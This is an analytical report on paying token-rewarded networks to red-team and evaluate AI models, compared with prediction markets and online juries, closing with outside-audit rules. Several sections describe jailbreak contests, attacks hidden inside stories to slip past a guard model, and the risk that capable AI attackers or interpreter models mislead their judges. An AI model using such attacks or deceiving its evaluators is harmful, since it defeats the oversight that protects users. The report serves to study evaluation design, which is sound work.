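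The validators' software downloads finished weights from Trishool's platform and writes them to the blockchain, so the validators don't set the scores themselves. Those who follow the procedure agree perfectly under Yuma Consensus, but their agreement adds no independent check. Anyone using the scores would have to trust whoever runs the platform.

The TAO Daily's *How Trishool Scales Anthropic's Petri Framework through Bittensor* reports that in this phase, 392 contributors took part in 32 challenges over ten weeks and wrote thousands of scenarios. Trishool kept 200 and submitted them for inclusion in Petri, which had started with 111 seed scenarios. About 130 of the 200 give the tested model tools such as databases, and the rest are conversations. Some have variants that change one detail, such as the severity of misconduct, so researchers can see which details affect the model's behavior.

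According to the article, filtering removed about 40% of the candidates. If the 200 seeds that Trishool kept were the other 60%, filtering began with only about 330 candidates, so most of the "thousands" must have dropped out earlier. The article also claims 6,000 hours of work, which is 30 hours for each seed kept. It gives no failure rates for any AI model. This phase produced test material, which others can inspect and use without trusting the network's scores.

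### A guard model and its customers

In its second phase, Trishool pays miners to attack a guard model, a smaller AI model that blocks harmful requests and replies. Trishool's *Challenge Number #0004* describes an April 2026 contest. The target was an AI agent running on the open model Qwen3 32B, with a guard model enforcing rules about illegal drugs and personal information. Miners had four days to submit attacks on 12 questions, for a maximum score of 24.

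Astroware, the company behind Trishool, has published a guard model called Halo. Astroware's *Halo4B guard alpha v1* explains that the company adds confirmed attacks from subnet 23 to Halo's training data. The original model had failed to flag one group of these attacks, which hid harmful instructions inside stories. This is a sensible use of an open network, because Astroware can check an attack before training on it. However, blocking known attacks doesn't show how well Halo resists new ones.

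The reported customers use Halo rather than Trishool's evaluations. The TAO Daily's *Chutes Adopts Trishool's Halo Guard in a Major Bittensor Product Deployment* names Chutes, itself a Bittensor subnet, and a later article on Velantris describes a partnership with another company. Trishool has also joined Anthropic's Claude Partner Network. The TAO Daily calls this a significant commercial validation, but membership is not evidence that Anthropic uses Trishool's findings.

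Astroware's *Products* carries the slogan "Trusted by UAE AI Office, Fortune 500s, and 500+ decentralized nodes", which doesn't identify any test result the office has used. The TAO Daily's *Ventura Labs Hosts Nav Kumar*, an interview with Nav Kumar of Trishool, listed scoring models for labs and government agencies as a future phase. The launch announcement also promised "cryptographic safety proofs", but in the published procedure, validators run Petri without such proofs.

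### Aurelius changes course

Aurelius, on subnet 37, began with a more direct form of safety testing. In its *Protocol Architecture*, miners look for prompts that make a model respond in unsafe, biased or deceptive ways. They submit the prompt, the response and scores from automated tools. Validators run the prompt again on the same model, check the scores and judge whether the failure is meaningful. A body called the Tribunate chooses the tools, writes the scoring rules and adjusts the rewards, so it would have great influence over what counts as a failure.

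Aurelius' *Scoring & Rubrics* asks validators to rate responses on criteria including factuality, ethical safety and coherence. People can reproduce a response exactly and still disagree about each of these. Aurelius' *Data Access* describes a planned public dataset in which hashes ensure "full reproducibility". Hashes can show that a record hasn't been altered, but they can't ensure that a model will give the same answer again.

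When Aurelius launched, miners attacked a single open model, and validators scored the results with standard moderation software. Founder Austin McCaffrey planned to sell independent benchmarking to AI developers and expected the first revenue within a year, according to The TAO Daily's *Aurelius (Subnet 37) Analyzes the Case for Decentralized AI Alignment*.

The project has since moved away from testing models. In a later white paper, Aurelius proposes simulations in which many AI agents interact and face the consequences of their choices. Miners compete to improve the simulations, and the resulting text is meant to train better-behaved models. Aurelius asked readers how to check whether this data works, beyond benchmark scores. Subnet 37 may produce useful training data, but under this plan it doesn't supply outside evaluations of existing models.

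### Can attackers mislead the judges?

Aurelius pays attackers to break AI models and relies on people to judge the results. When it presented its first white paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, a commenter questioned this design. If some attackers are AI systems good enough to break any model, they may also be able to mislead the judges, who would then give false feedback and could lose their stakes. The commenter worried that the project would replace the problem of aligning AI with the problem of aligning Aurelius.

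Aurelius replied that miners compete against misaligned AI models, not against validators, and that validators reward whatever meets the protocol's criteria. The author then asked the forum what those criteria should be.

The reply answers part of the objection, since a validator loses nothing when a miner finds a real failure. But a miner who earns tokens by convincing a validator still has a reason to mislead it. Suppose an accepted report pays 100 tokens, a real failure takes ten hours to find, and a convincing fake takes one hour. Honest miners earn 10 tokens an hour. Faking pays more unless validators reject at least 90% of fakes, and a more capable attacker can make fakes harder to reject.

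Rerunning prompts, as Aurelius planned, would expose invented responses. It wouldn't expose a real but harmless response that a miner presents as dangerous, such as a list of plausible chemical steps that don't work. AI judges may not help, since much larger models misled the judges in the Berkeley experiments. The commenter's objection therefore applies most strongly to failures that only an expert can recognize, and hardly at all to a model revealing a secret password, which software can check.

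### A contest to steer a model

In 2026, Aurelius and Apex (subnet 1) held a joint contest on steering, or changing a model's behavior by altering the numbers it calculates internally. The TAO Daily's *Apex x Aurelius* presented the contest as a step toward detecting deception inside AI models. Aurelius had earlier taken over subnet 37 from Macrocosmos, the company that runs Apex.

Macrocosmos' *Aurelius Steering Competition* describes a contest in which miners submitted a direction (a list of 3,840 numbers) and a strength. The scoring software multiplied the direction by the strength and added the result at one point inside Google's Gemma 3 12B model. It then gave the model 150 hidden prompts and used fixed detectors, such as word lists, to measure how often the target concept appeared. The four possible concepts were birthday cake, medical disclaimers, positive sentiment and hedging.

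Miners could have won with gibberish, because a model that repeats "birthday cake" endlessly satisfies a word list. Macrocosmos therefore had an unsteered copy of Gemma reject incoherent replies. This judge also rejected 15% to 20% of ordinary replies from the unsteered model. Another rule rewarded gentler steering:

$$\text{score}=\frac{h\,e^{-p/555{,}000}-b}{1-b}$$

Here $h$ is the share of replies that are coherent and contain the concept, $b$ is the unsteered model's score, and $p$ is the strength multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries. Negative scores count as zero.

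Suppose two steering directions, each applied at a strength of 12,000, make every reply coherent and mention birthday cake, which the unsteered model never does. The direction spread evenly over all 3,840 numbers scores 0.26, while the one that uses only 100 of them equally scores 0.81. Anyone can recalculate these scores, but they partly reflect the organizers' preference for concentrated directions.

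The contest protected against cheating better than a vote would, because it fixed the model and the scoring software, drew new prompts and kept entries hidden until after the round. But the organizers ran the scoring centrally, and Macrocosmos instructs validators in *Subnet 1 Apex* to collect the scores from its server. By November 22, 2026, Macrocosmos listed the contest as ended. Apex was still running, with two contests in controlling simulated robots and one in reducing network delays. The joint contest's rules never covered deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which the organizers had hoped to add later.

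At the announcement, McCaffrey acknowledged that an AI model that interprets another model's internal numbers might itself give misleading reports. He argued that training the interpreter only on the link between those numbers and the other model's output gives some protection, because it avoids rewards for human approval, which he thinks encourage models to fake good behavior. The contest didn't test this argument.

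### Judging by competition

Apex had also tried to judge quality without a scoring rule. *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks* (Quinque, Brady and Cruz, 2026) describes a game in which software run by either a validator or a miner, chosen with equal probability, answers a question. $N$ miners then guess whether a validator or a miner wrote the answer. Each correct guesser earns $1/N$ points. If $c$ of them are correct, the answerer earns $1-c/N$, but the network destroys any points that a validator earns. Validators get more time and better tools, so miners have to find ways to match their answers with less.

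The game rewards miners for giving answers that resemble the validators', and Quinque and colleagues assume that validators are trustworthy. If the validators' software always failed to detect a certain danger, a miner would earn the most by failing to report it too. The game could make it cheaper to imitate a good safety evaluator, but someone would first have to establish that the evaluator was good.

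Quinque and colleagues also argue that groups of colluding miners can't last. Colluders tell each other which answers they wrote, which makes the validators' answers easier to recognize. In the paper's calculations, this raises colluders' pay but raises outsiders' pay even more, so members have a reason to leave.

That reasoning fails if one person owns the whole group. Suppose a person runs half the miners, and every miner can normally tell miners' answers from validators' answers 60% of the time. If everyone plays honestly, each half of the miners earns 40% of all points. If the owner's miners instead say "miner" whenever one of them wrote the answer and "validator" otherwise, they earn 42.5% and the other miners earn 47.5%. The owner gains 2.5 percentage points over honest play and has no partners who might leave to earn the outsiders' higher share.

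The paper calculates that points would track skill closely after each of 256 miners had answered about once, with 100 miners guessing each time. The calculation uses a model in which skill is a single number. Quinque and colleagues call the scheme's use on subnets 1 and 34 successful but report no measurements from either. The TAO Daily nevertheless described the scheme as "a working system producing measurable progress". BitMind (2024), the project on subnet 34, concedes it can't directly measure whether a sample is correct without ground truth.

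In Apex's current contests, Macrocosmos instead asks customers to define what "better" means and turns their definition into a scoring function. Macrocosmos had warned in *Language Models* that complex scoring methods are more likely to be exploited.

### A jailbreak report and a clean result

The most promising of these designs pay for results that others can reproduce. The TAO Daily's *Perturb (SN26)* describes a subnet where miners look for tiny changes to an image that make an AI model misclassify it. Finding such a change takes a lot of computation, but checking it takes one run of the model. Feval, on subnet 47, has miners commit to 10,000 results before it selects 320 of them for validators to check. If 100 results were false, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, but if only ten were false, the chance would be 28%. Feval currently covers mathematics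 and instruction following, so it isn't a safety test, but the same procedure could check records of attacks.

Repeating a test can establish different things for different claims. Suppose two miners, Ana and Ben, test the same version of a model. Ana reports a prompt that makes the model give forbidden instructions in about 80% of attempts. Ben reports that he tried 1,000 prompts and none worked.

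Validators can run Ana's prompt ten times. If she is right about the rate, the chance that none of the runs produces a harmful reply is about one in ten million. One harmful reply is enough to show that the failure is possible, and the validators don't need to know who Ana is or how much stake she has.

They can also rerun Ben's 1,000 prompts and get 1,000 safe replies. This confirms what he did, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. If he drew his prompts at random from a large collection in which one prompt in 10,000 works, he had about a 90% chance of finding nothing. He would have needed about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding a failure. A real attacker wouldn't choose prompts at random and could start with Ana's prompt.

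Both reports can therefore be honest and accurate. A subnet can safely pay Ana for her result. But if it pays Ben for finding nothing, it also rewards people who choose weak prompts, even when a cryptographic proof shows they ran those prompts.

### Contests and bounties with a central judge

An unclaimed prize can give some evidence that a model is safe, because many people had a reason to look for a failure. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. The company reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. That February, it opened a later version to the public for a week, and 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The versions differed, so the later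 result doesn't prove the earlier one wrong, but it shows that an unclaimed prize is weak evidence about the safety of the next version.

Contests are better at producing failures. In spring 2025, participants in a contest run by the company Gray Swan sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Many of the successful attacks may exploit the same flaw, so the number of separate weaknesses could be much smaller. Trishool's duplicate check, which rejects seeds too close to earlier ones, has a similar limitation because a thorough rewrite of an old idea could pass.

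Trishool and Apex differ from these contests in offering token payments and open, largely anonymous participation. Their judging isn't independent, because each has a central platform that supplies the scores. A known contest organizer at least has a reputation to lose, although a developer that judges attacks on its own model has a conflict of interest.

Open rewards also attract false reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026. Fewer than 5% of the reports they received in 2025 described real security flaws, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. A subnet could have software replay each jailbreak before a person reads the report, but people would still have to judge replies whose harm is unclear.

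Fees can discourage careless submissions. Apex charges $20 per entry in several of its robot contests. If a false report had a 1% chance of earning $500, its expected reward would be $5, so a $20 fee would make it unprofitable. At a 5% chance, the expected reward would be $25, which exceeds the fee. A fee therefore deters false reports only if the judges are hard to fool.

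## Evidence from prediction markets and online juries

Prediction markets pay people according to how their bets on future events turn out, so fooling judges gains little if the event shows who was right. The largest blockchain-based market also uses token votes to settle disputed bets, and online juries use similar votes for disputes that no later event will settle. Prediction markets and online juries have handled real money for years, whereas token-paid safety testing is new.

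### Why a bet rewards accuracy

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a "yes" share costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying one. Such purchases push the price up, so people often read the price as the traders' combined estimate of the probability.

On Bittensor, a validator that is the only one to detect a failure loses income for disagreeing with the others. In a prediction market, the same disagreement can be profitable because the payout depends on what happens rather than on what most traders believe. Suppose most traders doubt that anyone will publish a working jailbreak for a new model within a month, so "yes" shares cost 10 cents. If the price didn't rise while she was buying, a researcher who had found a jailbreak could buy 1,000 shares for $100, publish the jailbreak and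 collect $1,000.

### How accurate the prices are

Polymarket, the best-known blockchain-based market, handled about $110 billion in trades between November 2022 and September 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). This figure counts each share at its face value of $1.

*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Polymarket's prices with the results of professional basketball games. For 1,136 contracts from the 2026 season, the average gap between a team's price and how often teams at that price won was under 3 percentage points. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.203, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Prices became slightly more accurate as games approached. A trading strategy trained on 2025 games lost money in 2026, which suggests that the prices were hard to beat.

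The evidence on inflation is more limited. Jia and colleagues show three months in detail. In two of them, Polymarket's estimate was closer to the official figure than a forecast by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and in the third both missed. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites research in which markets were closer than polls to the result 74% of the time across five US presidential races.

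Prediction markets on basketball and elections attract many traders, who can study long records of similar events. A market on how a new AI model will behave would have fewer informed traders and little history to study.

### Manipulating the price or the event

Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that people can try to manipulate a market's price, the event it is about, or its settlement. Rahman and colleagues describe a failed attempt to move prices in a 2024 market, with $44 million in trades, on whom a documentary would name as Bitcoin's inventor. Someone circulated fake end credits, and a long-dormant social media account posted a false claim. Prices hardly moved, although they did respond to a truthful news report. This is one example, and the researchers judged in hindsight which price movements mattered.

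The filmmakers knew the answer but apparently didn't trade, so the price didn't reflect what they knew. AI markets would have a similar problem, because a developer's employees know the most about an unreleased model. Excluding them would keep them from profiting from company secrets, but the market would lose its best-informed traders.

In a prediction market, manipulating the event being bet on can be easier than misleading other traders. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence consistent with traders moving Bitcoin's price just before short-term bets on it settled. In AI testing, a developer could bet that its model will pass a hidden test and then train the model on leaked questions. Someone who bets that a serious incident will happen could profit by causing one.

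### Markets on whether studies will replicate

Some experiments used markets to predict whether a published scientific finding would hold up when others repeated the study, a question closer to AI evaluation. Before each repeat, researchers gave scientists money to trade contracts that paid out if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects and found that the markets favored the correct outcome for 73% of 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated, so always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time.

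The scientists' average survey answers predicted the outcomes almost as well as market prices did, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.58 respectively. A market may be more useful on an open network, where nobody knows who the experts are, because people who know more have reason to bet more. But the organizers recruited the participants, so the experiments didn't test this.

The markets also didn't replace the repeated studies, because traders couldn't be paid until someone had run them. An AI market would need tests for the same reason. A network that could afford to test only 10 of 100 models could open a market on each, choose 10 at random to test after trading closed, and refund the bets on the rest. The prices would then serve as estimates for the 90 untested models. But each bet would have only a one-in-ten chance of being settled, so a trader who expected to make 10 cents per share on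 a settled bet would make 1 cent per share on average and might not bother to investigate.

### AI questions that an event can settle

| Bet | What would settle it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model will refuse at least 95% of the harmful requests in a hidden test | The score, after an organizer runs the test and publishes the questions | The organizer leaks the questions or chooses easy ones |
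| Someone will get past the safeguards of a fixed version of a model within 30 days | A published jailbreak that others can reproduce | The finder keeps it secret or sells it |
| A developer will report a serious incident this year | A public report | The developer doesn't report the incident |

In the last two rows, "no" wins if nothing becomes public, even if the model failed. Someone who holds "no" shares could profit by buying a jailbreak from its finder and hiding it.

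A forecast can also change what happens. If a developer learns from a high price that its safeguards are weak, it may fix them, and traders who were right about the weakness lose their bets. Tying the bet to one specific version avoids this, as long as outsiders can still test that version.

Markets are also poor at pricing rare events that are far off. Suppose a serious incident has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "no" share that will probably pay $1 in a year is worth about 95 cents today, so the price could suggest a risk of nearly 5%.

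No event will show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Traders could bet on whether a named institute will find such an ability, but the price would then be a forecast of the institute's verdict.

### How UMA settles a bet

Even when an event is public, someone has to tell the blockchain what happened. Polymarket uses UMA, an oracle that accepts a reported outcome unless somebody challenges it:

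1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to challenge it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
3. A first challenge can reset the question so that someone can propose an outcome again. A later challenge can send it to a vote.
4. People who have staked UMA tokens vote under seal and then reveal their votes. An outcome needs 65% to win, and those who voted against it lose some of their stake.

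A vote takes two to four days. UMA can also restrict who may propose an outcome, so proposing isn't always open to everyone.

UMA's voters, like Bittensor's validators, gain by agreeing with the majority. Rahman and colleagues explain that this often works because the truth is an obvious answer on which voters can coordinate. If an election has a clear winner, each voter expects the others to name that person. Voters judging whether a chatbot's borderline reply is harmful have no such obvious answer.

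### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, token holders settled a Polymarket bet wrongly even though anyone could check the facts. The bet, which drew about $7 million in trades, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed settling it as "yes" although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but the token holders accepted it. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) uses the case to show that public evidence can't protect a market whose settlement process is insecure.

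According to Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, one participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a UMA vote. Other voters probably voted the same way, since 25% is well short of the 65% required. Few would have been needed, because in 2025 the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%.

Liu and colleagues explain why such an attack can be profitable. Once the correct answer is clear, shares in the wrong one cost almost nothing. At 2 cents each, $10,000 buys 500,000 shares, which pay $500,000 if the vote goes the wrong way. UMA has no independent check on the vote, so the honest minority loses stake and the attackers lose none. The main deterrent is that UMA's token might lose value.

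### How often disputes arise and how they end

Disputes are rare. Jia and colleagues count 4,334 among 2.12 million proposals up to September 2026, or 0.2%. Nechepurenko finds 1,604 among 159,447 in a smaller set of records, or 1%, and Kota reports about 1.5%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) counts markets instead of proposals and finds disputes in 558 of 140,582, or 0.4%. Those 558 markets had $972 million in trading, so disputes may be more common where more money is at stake.

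A low dispute rate on Polymarket does not establish a low error rate, because nobody counts the wrong outcomes that went unchallenged. Questions about an AI system's behavior would probably cause more disputes than Polymarket's questions, many of which are about sports scores or cryptocurrency prices that people can look up.

Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 dispute votes from before June 2026. In 54% of them, voters ruled that the proposal had come too early. Another 25% ended in "yes", 19% in "no" and 2% in "unknown". These figures don't show how often the voters were right.

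Wen and colleagues asked AI models with web access to settle 259 disputed markets, using only information from before the vote. The best model agreed with UMA's result in 232 of them, or about 90%. In the other 27, either the model or the voters may have been wrong. The researchers treat UMA's result as correct, so they would mark a model wrong for rightly answering "no" to the Ukraine question.

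People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether they fit a question's wording. One market, with more than $200 million in trades, was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. UMA's voters ruled "no". People could disagree in the same way about whether a model's reply is "dangerous". Careful wording can help, but AI models given only the rules did little better than chance at predicting which markets would be disputed.

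Market creators can also clarify the rules after trading has begun. Nechepurenko determined when 1,549 of these clarifications were made. Most came before anyone had proposed an outcome but after the software had opened a request for settlement, which it can do long before the event. A clarification can therefore decide a bet without a vote.

Panels of AI models are an alternative to token votes, but Kota finds only a small benefit. On 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange that settles its own markets, three AI models voting independently were right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident but mistaken models persuaded the others. The models also tended to get the same questions wrong. All three agreed with high confidence on only 47% of the questions, and were right on 97.9% of those. Kota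 proposes sending the rest to people.

### Matching the stake to the bet

Liu and colleagues, who work at Yale, Duke and the company Runlet Labs, propose a settlement system in which voters risk more when more money depends on the result. For each disputed market, the software estimates how much someone could gain from a false result, using the value of the outstanding bets. If $\pi$ is that gain and $\alpha$ is the share of votes needed to win, voters must commit a total stake of at least

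$$r=\frac{\pi}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a false result would be worth $650,000 to attackers and winning takes 65% of the votes. Voters must commit $1 million before the vote can start. Attackers would then need at least $650,000 of the committed stake to win, and the system could confiscate all of it, so they couldn't profit.

Voters can commit the same stake to several markets, so the system also has to check that nobody is covering too much at once. If $w_{ij}$ is voter $i$'s commitment to market $j$, $W_j$ is the total commitment to that market and $\sigma_i$ is the voter's whole stake, the condition is

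$$\sum_j r_j\,\frac{w_{ij}}{W_j}\le\sigma_i.$$

If two markets each needed $600,000, a voter with $1 million who was their only backer could cover just one at a time, so the other would have to wait. If a second voter with $1 million joined both markets, each voter would cover $600,000 in total and both votes could go ahead.

Liu and colleagues prove that no group of voters can profit from a false result if every market meets these conditions. In the proof, they divide the gain from each false result among the voters who supported it, in proportion to their votes. The first condition limits each voter's share to the stake they used in that market. The second limits the total of a voter's shares from several markets to their whole stake. The attackers' total gain therefore can't exceed what they lose.

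Confiscation depends on a second tier of trusted reviewers. After the vote, anyone can post a bond and ask a reviewer to examine the result. If the reviewer finds it wrong, the system confiscates the stake behind it and compensates those who lost money. The review doesn't reverse the result, although the reviewer can decide a market directly if it is too large for the available stake.

The system also pays people to take part, setting a reward for each disputed market that voters share in proportion to their stakes. Liu and colleagues simulated this with records of 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets and UMA voters' stakes at the time. In 24 markets, the total available stake was too small to make an attack unprofitable. Of the rest, 99% needed a reward of at most about $20 if checking the facts cost each voter an average of 20 cents, $120 if it cost $1, and $480 if it cost $4.

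Four dollars pays for about 20 minutes of work at $12 an hour, and safety testing would cost much more. The required reward rises in proportion to the cost of checking, so if each voter had to run a $2,000 test, the $120 figure would become $240,000. The low rewards are also possible because one or a few large voters can often supply enough stake. That may make an attack unprofitable, but it provides few independent opinions.

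The proof assumes that each question has a correct answer, that every voter has checked the evidence and learned that answer, that someone appeals every manipulated result in time, and that the reviewer is right. The model therefore leaves out voters who skip the work, the main concern in token-paid evaluation. It also measures the possible gain from manipulation by the bets on the platform, which can be far smaller than what a developer would gain from a false safety verdict.

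The need for a reviewer shows that staking works only if someone can tell which answers are true. A safety-testing network might need an institute to do this. The institute would have much less work if it reviewed only appeals, and it could check a reported jailbreak by replaying it. But to check a report of no failures, it might have to search for failures itself. Compensation would also come too late if a model that the network had wrongly called safe had already harmed people.

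Deposits can make honesty pay even if the reviewer is sometimes wrong. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) analyzes a sale in which, if the buyer and seller disagree, each posts a deposit and an arbiter decides who wins. If the price is $x$ and the arbiter is wrong with probability $\gamma$, honesty pays for both sides when the deposit is between $x\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and $x(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. For a $100 sale and an arbiter who is wrong 20% of the time, any deposit between $25 and $400 works. If the arbiter is wrong half the time or more, no deposit works.

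### Kleros and juries drawn by stake

Online juries decide questions that later events may never settle, such as whether a freelancer finished a job properly or whether a security flaw qualifies for a bounty. Kleros, on Ethereum, is the best-known example and has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. People stake its token, PNK, in a court for a certain type of dispute. The software draws jurors at random, and people who stake more are more likely to be drawn. The jurors examine the evidence and submit sealed votes, which they reveal later. Those who voted with the majority receive fees and some of the minority's stake.

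A losing party can pay for an appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of 3 becomes 7, then 15, then 31. Each appeal makes bribery more expensive. If someone buys a majority of the tokens, the last resort is a fork, as on Augur.

The number of settled disputes does not indicate how many of them Kleros decided correctly, and neither Schuh nor the theoretical study below reports a measured error rate. Researchers could estimate one by having experts decide a random sample of old cases without seeing the verdicts.

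### When strategic jurors do the work

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, model jurors who care only about their pay. Each decides how much effort to spend on a yes-or-no case, and then whether to vote for the answer they found or for the opposite. In their main example, a juror who spends effort $x$ finds the correct answer with probability

$$f(x)=1-\tfrac12 e^{-x}.$$

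A juror who makes no effort is right half the time, and each additional unit of effort helps less than the one before. Suppose a unit of effort costs one token, and voting for the correct answer pays $Q$ tokens more than voting for the wrong one. If $Q$ is 2 or less, the juror does best by making no effort. Above that, the best effort is $\ln(Q/2)$, which makes the juror right with probability $1-1/Q$. Accuracy is then 75% when $Q$ is 4 and 90% when $Q$ is 10.

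But $Q$ depends on the other jurors. If none of them examines the case and all vote at random, the correct answer is no more likely to win than the wrong one. A juror who makes an effort can then expect no more pay than one who doesn't, however large the reward. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that making no effort is therefore always an equilibrium. They also prove that for every equilibrium that tends to produce correct verdicts, there is another in which jurors do the same work for the same pay but vote for the opposite answers, and so tend to produce wrong verdicts.

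In simulations, 100 jurors began by making some effort and voting honestly, then adjusted to how the others had voted. Verdicts became reliable if the rewards were large enough, the initial effort was high enough and most jurors were well informed. If most were misinformed, meaning that studying a case led them further from the truth, large rewards made the verdicts consistently wrong. AI judges could be misinformed in this way if a model under test wrote explanations that misled them.

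The researchers calculated the lowest payments that would get 75% of jurors to vote correctly, but these payments often failed over many rounds. When votes were close, the difference in pay was small, so jurors worked less. This made the votes even closer, until the verdicts were mostly random.

### Accord

Accord, which Schuh proposed in October 2026, adapts Kleros to the Solana blockchain. A Kleros juror can hold several votes on a panel, but Accord gives each account one vote per panel, and stake affects only the chance of being drawn. A person can still use several accounts. Panels grow from 3 to at most 31 jurors. Each court can choose which token jurors must stake and can require them to hold a certain credential.

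In Schuh's example, a client and a freelancer disagree over 2,000 USDC (tokens worth about $1 each). Three jurors share a fee of 15 USDC, and a juror who votes against the final ruling loses 200 units of stake to those who voted for it. Because this penalty only moves stake between jurors, the panel earns about 15 USDC in total however it votes. Three jurors who agreed in advance to vote "refund" without reading the evidence would each earn 5 USDC, as much as three who studied the case and reached the same verdict. An appeal could expose them, but someone would have to pay for it.

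If $N$ jurors make independent mistakes and each is right with probability $p$, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P=\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom Nk p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

| Accuracy of each juror | Panel of 3 | Panel of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 13% |
| 55% | 57% | 71% |
| 90% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

Larger panels help only if jurors are right more than half the time. Schuh warns that shared misinformation reduces the benefit, because a panel whose members make the same mistakes acts like a smaller one. The first row also gives the chance that an attacker with 40% of the stake controls a panel. For an attacker with 60% of the stake, the chance rises from 65% with 3 jurors to 87% with 31, so appeals help the attacker.

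Bribery is a cheaper attack, and sealed votes don't prevent it. Schuh calculates that an attacker who bribes a majority of every panel must buy 30 votes. If the staked token is also USDC, each vote costs 205 USDC in the example (the fee plus the penalty), or 6,150 in total. But the attacker could let honest jurors decide the first three rounds, pay for the appeals and bribe only the last panel, which would take 16 votes and about 280 USDC in appeal costs, or roughly 3,560 in total. The p+epsilon attack could be cheaper still. These amounts are enough to protect a 2,000 USDC dispute, but an AI developer could easily afford them, so a safety court would need much larger penalties.

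An attacker who wins the first round can also pay the losing side not to appeal. In a safety case, the people a dangerous model might harm may not know that a dispute exists. Jurors with more than a third of the votes can block a ruling by refusing to reveal their votes, though they pay a penalty each time. The case then ends without a verdict, which could suit a developer if the rules allow a release unless a jury objects.

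Schuh used a computer to test the formulas and the method of drawing jurors, but did not test them on real disputes. The design lets each court decide what its jurors need to know. A safety court could require jurors to hold credentials from a professional body, which would then decide who is competent to judge.

### Comparing the three systems

| | Token-paid evaluation on Bittensor | Polymarket with UMA | Juries on Kleros and Accord |
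|---|---|---|---|
| What settles the truth | The stake-weighted median of validators' scores | A public event, or a token vote if people dispute the reported outcome | The majority of a randomly drawn panel |
| Who votes | The subnet's validators, weighted by stake | UMA token holders, weighted by stake and only in disputes | Jurors drawn by stake |
| What is at risk | Validators' future pay, but not their stake | Traders' bets, proposers' and challengers' bonds, and some of the voters' stake | Jurors' fees and part of their stake |
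| Who can overrule | No appeal against a score, though the subnet's owner can change the scoring rules | No independent reviewer after the vote | A larger panel on appeal, and on Kleros also a split of the network |

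## What labs and regulators ask of an outside evaluator

A token-paid network can set its own rules about who may evaluate an AI system, but if a developer or government is to rely on its evaluations, the network must also meet their rules for outside evaluators. Most of those rules date from 2025 or 2026, and several are voluntary or not yet in force.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies promised to set up internal controls on their most advanced models, a team to check that the controls work and a board committee to oversee them. They also promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants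 Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum standards for their controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before settling the standards that the auditors are supposed to check.

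The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and could gain from stricter standards. The quoted promise doesn't exclude a token-paid network, but a company would need to find someone with authority to sign a contract on the network's behalf.

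### State laws

As of July 2026, Illinois had the only US law requiring outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop models using more than a set amount of computing power.

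McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written shortly before the governor signed the law, describes the law's conditions for outside audits. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. The audit report must name the people who worked on it, explain their methods and describe how they managed conflicts of interest, and a lead auditor must sign it. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details before publishing the report, and DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives a state agency the right to see the full version.

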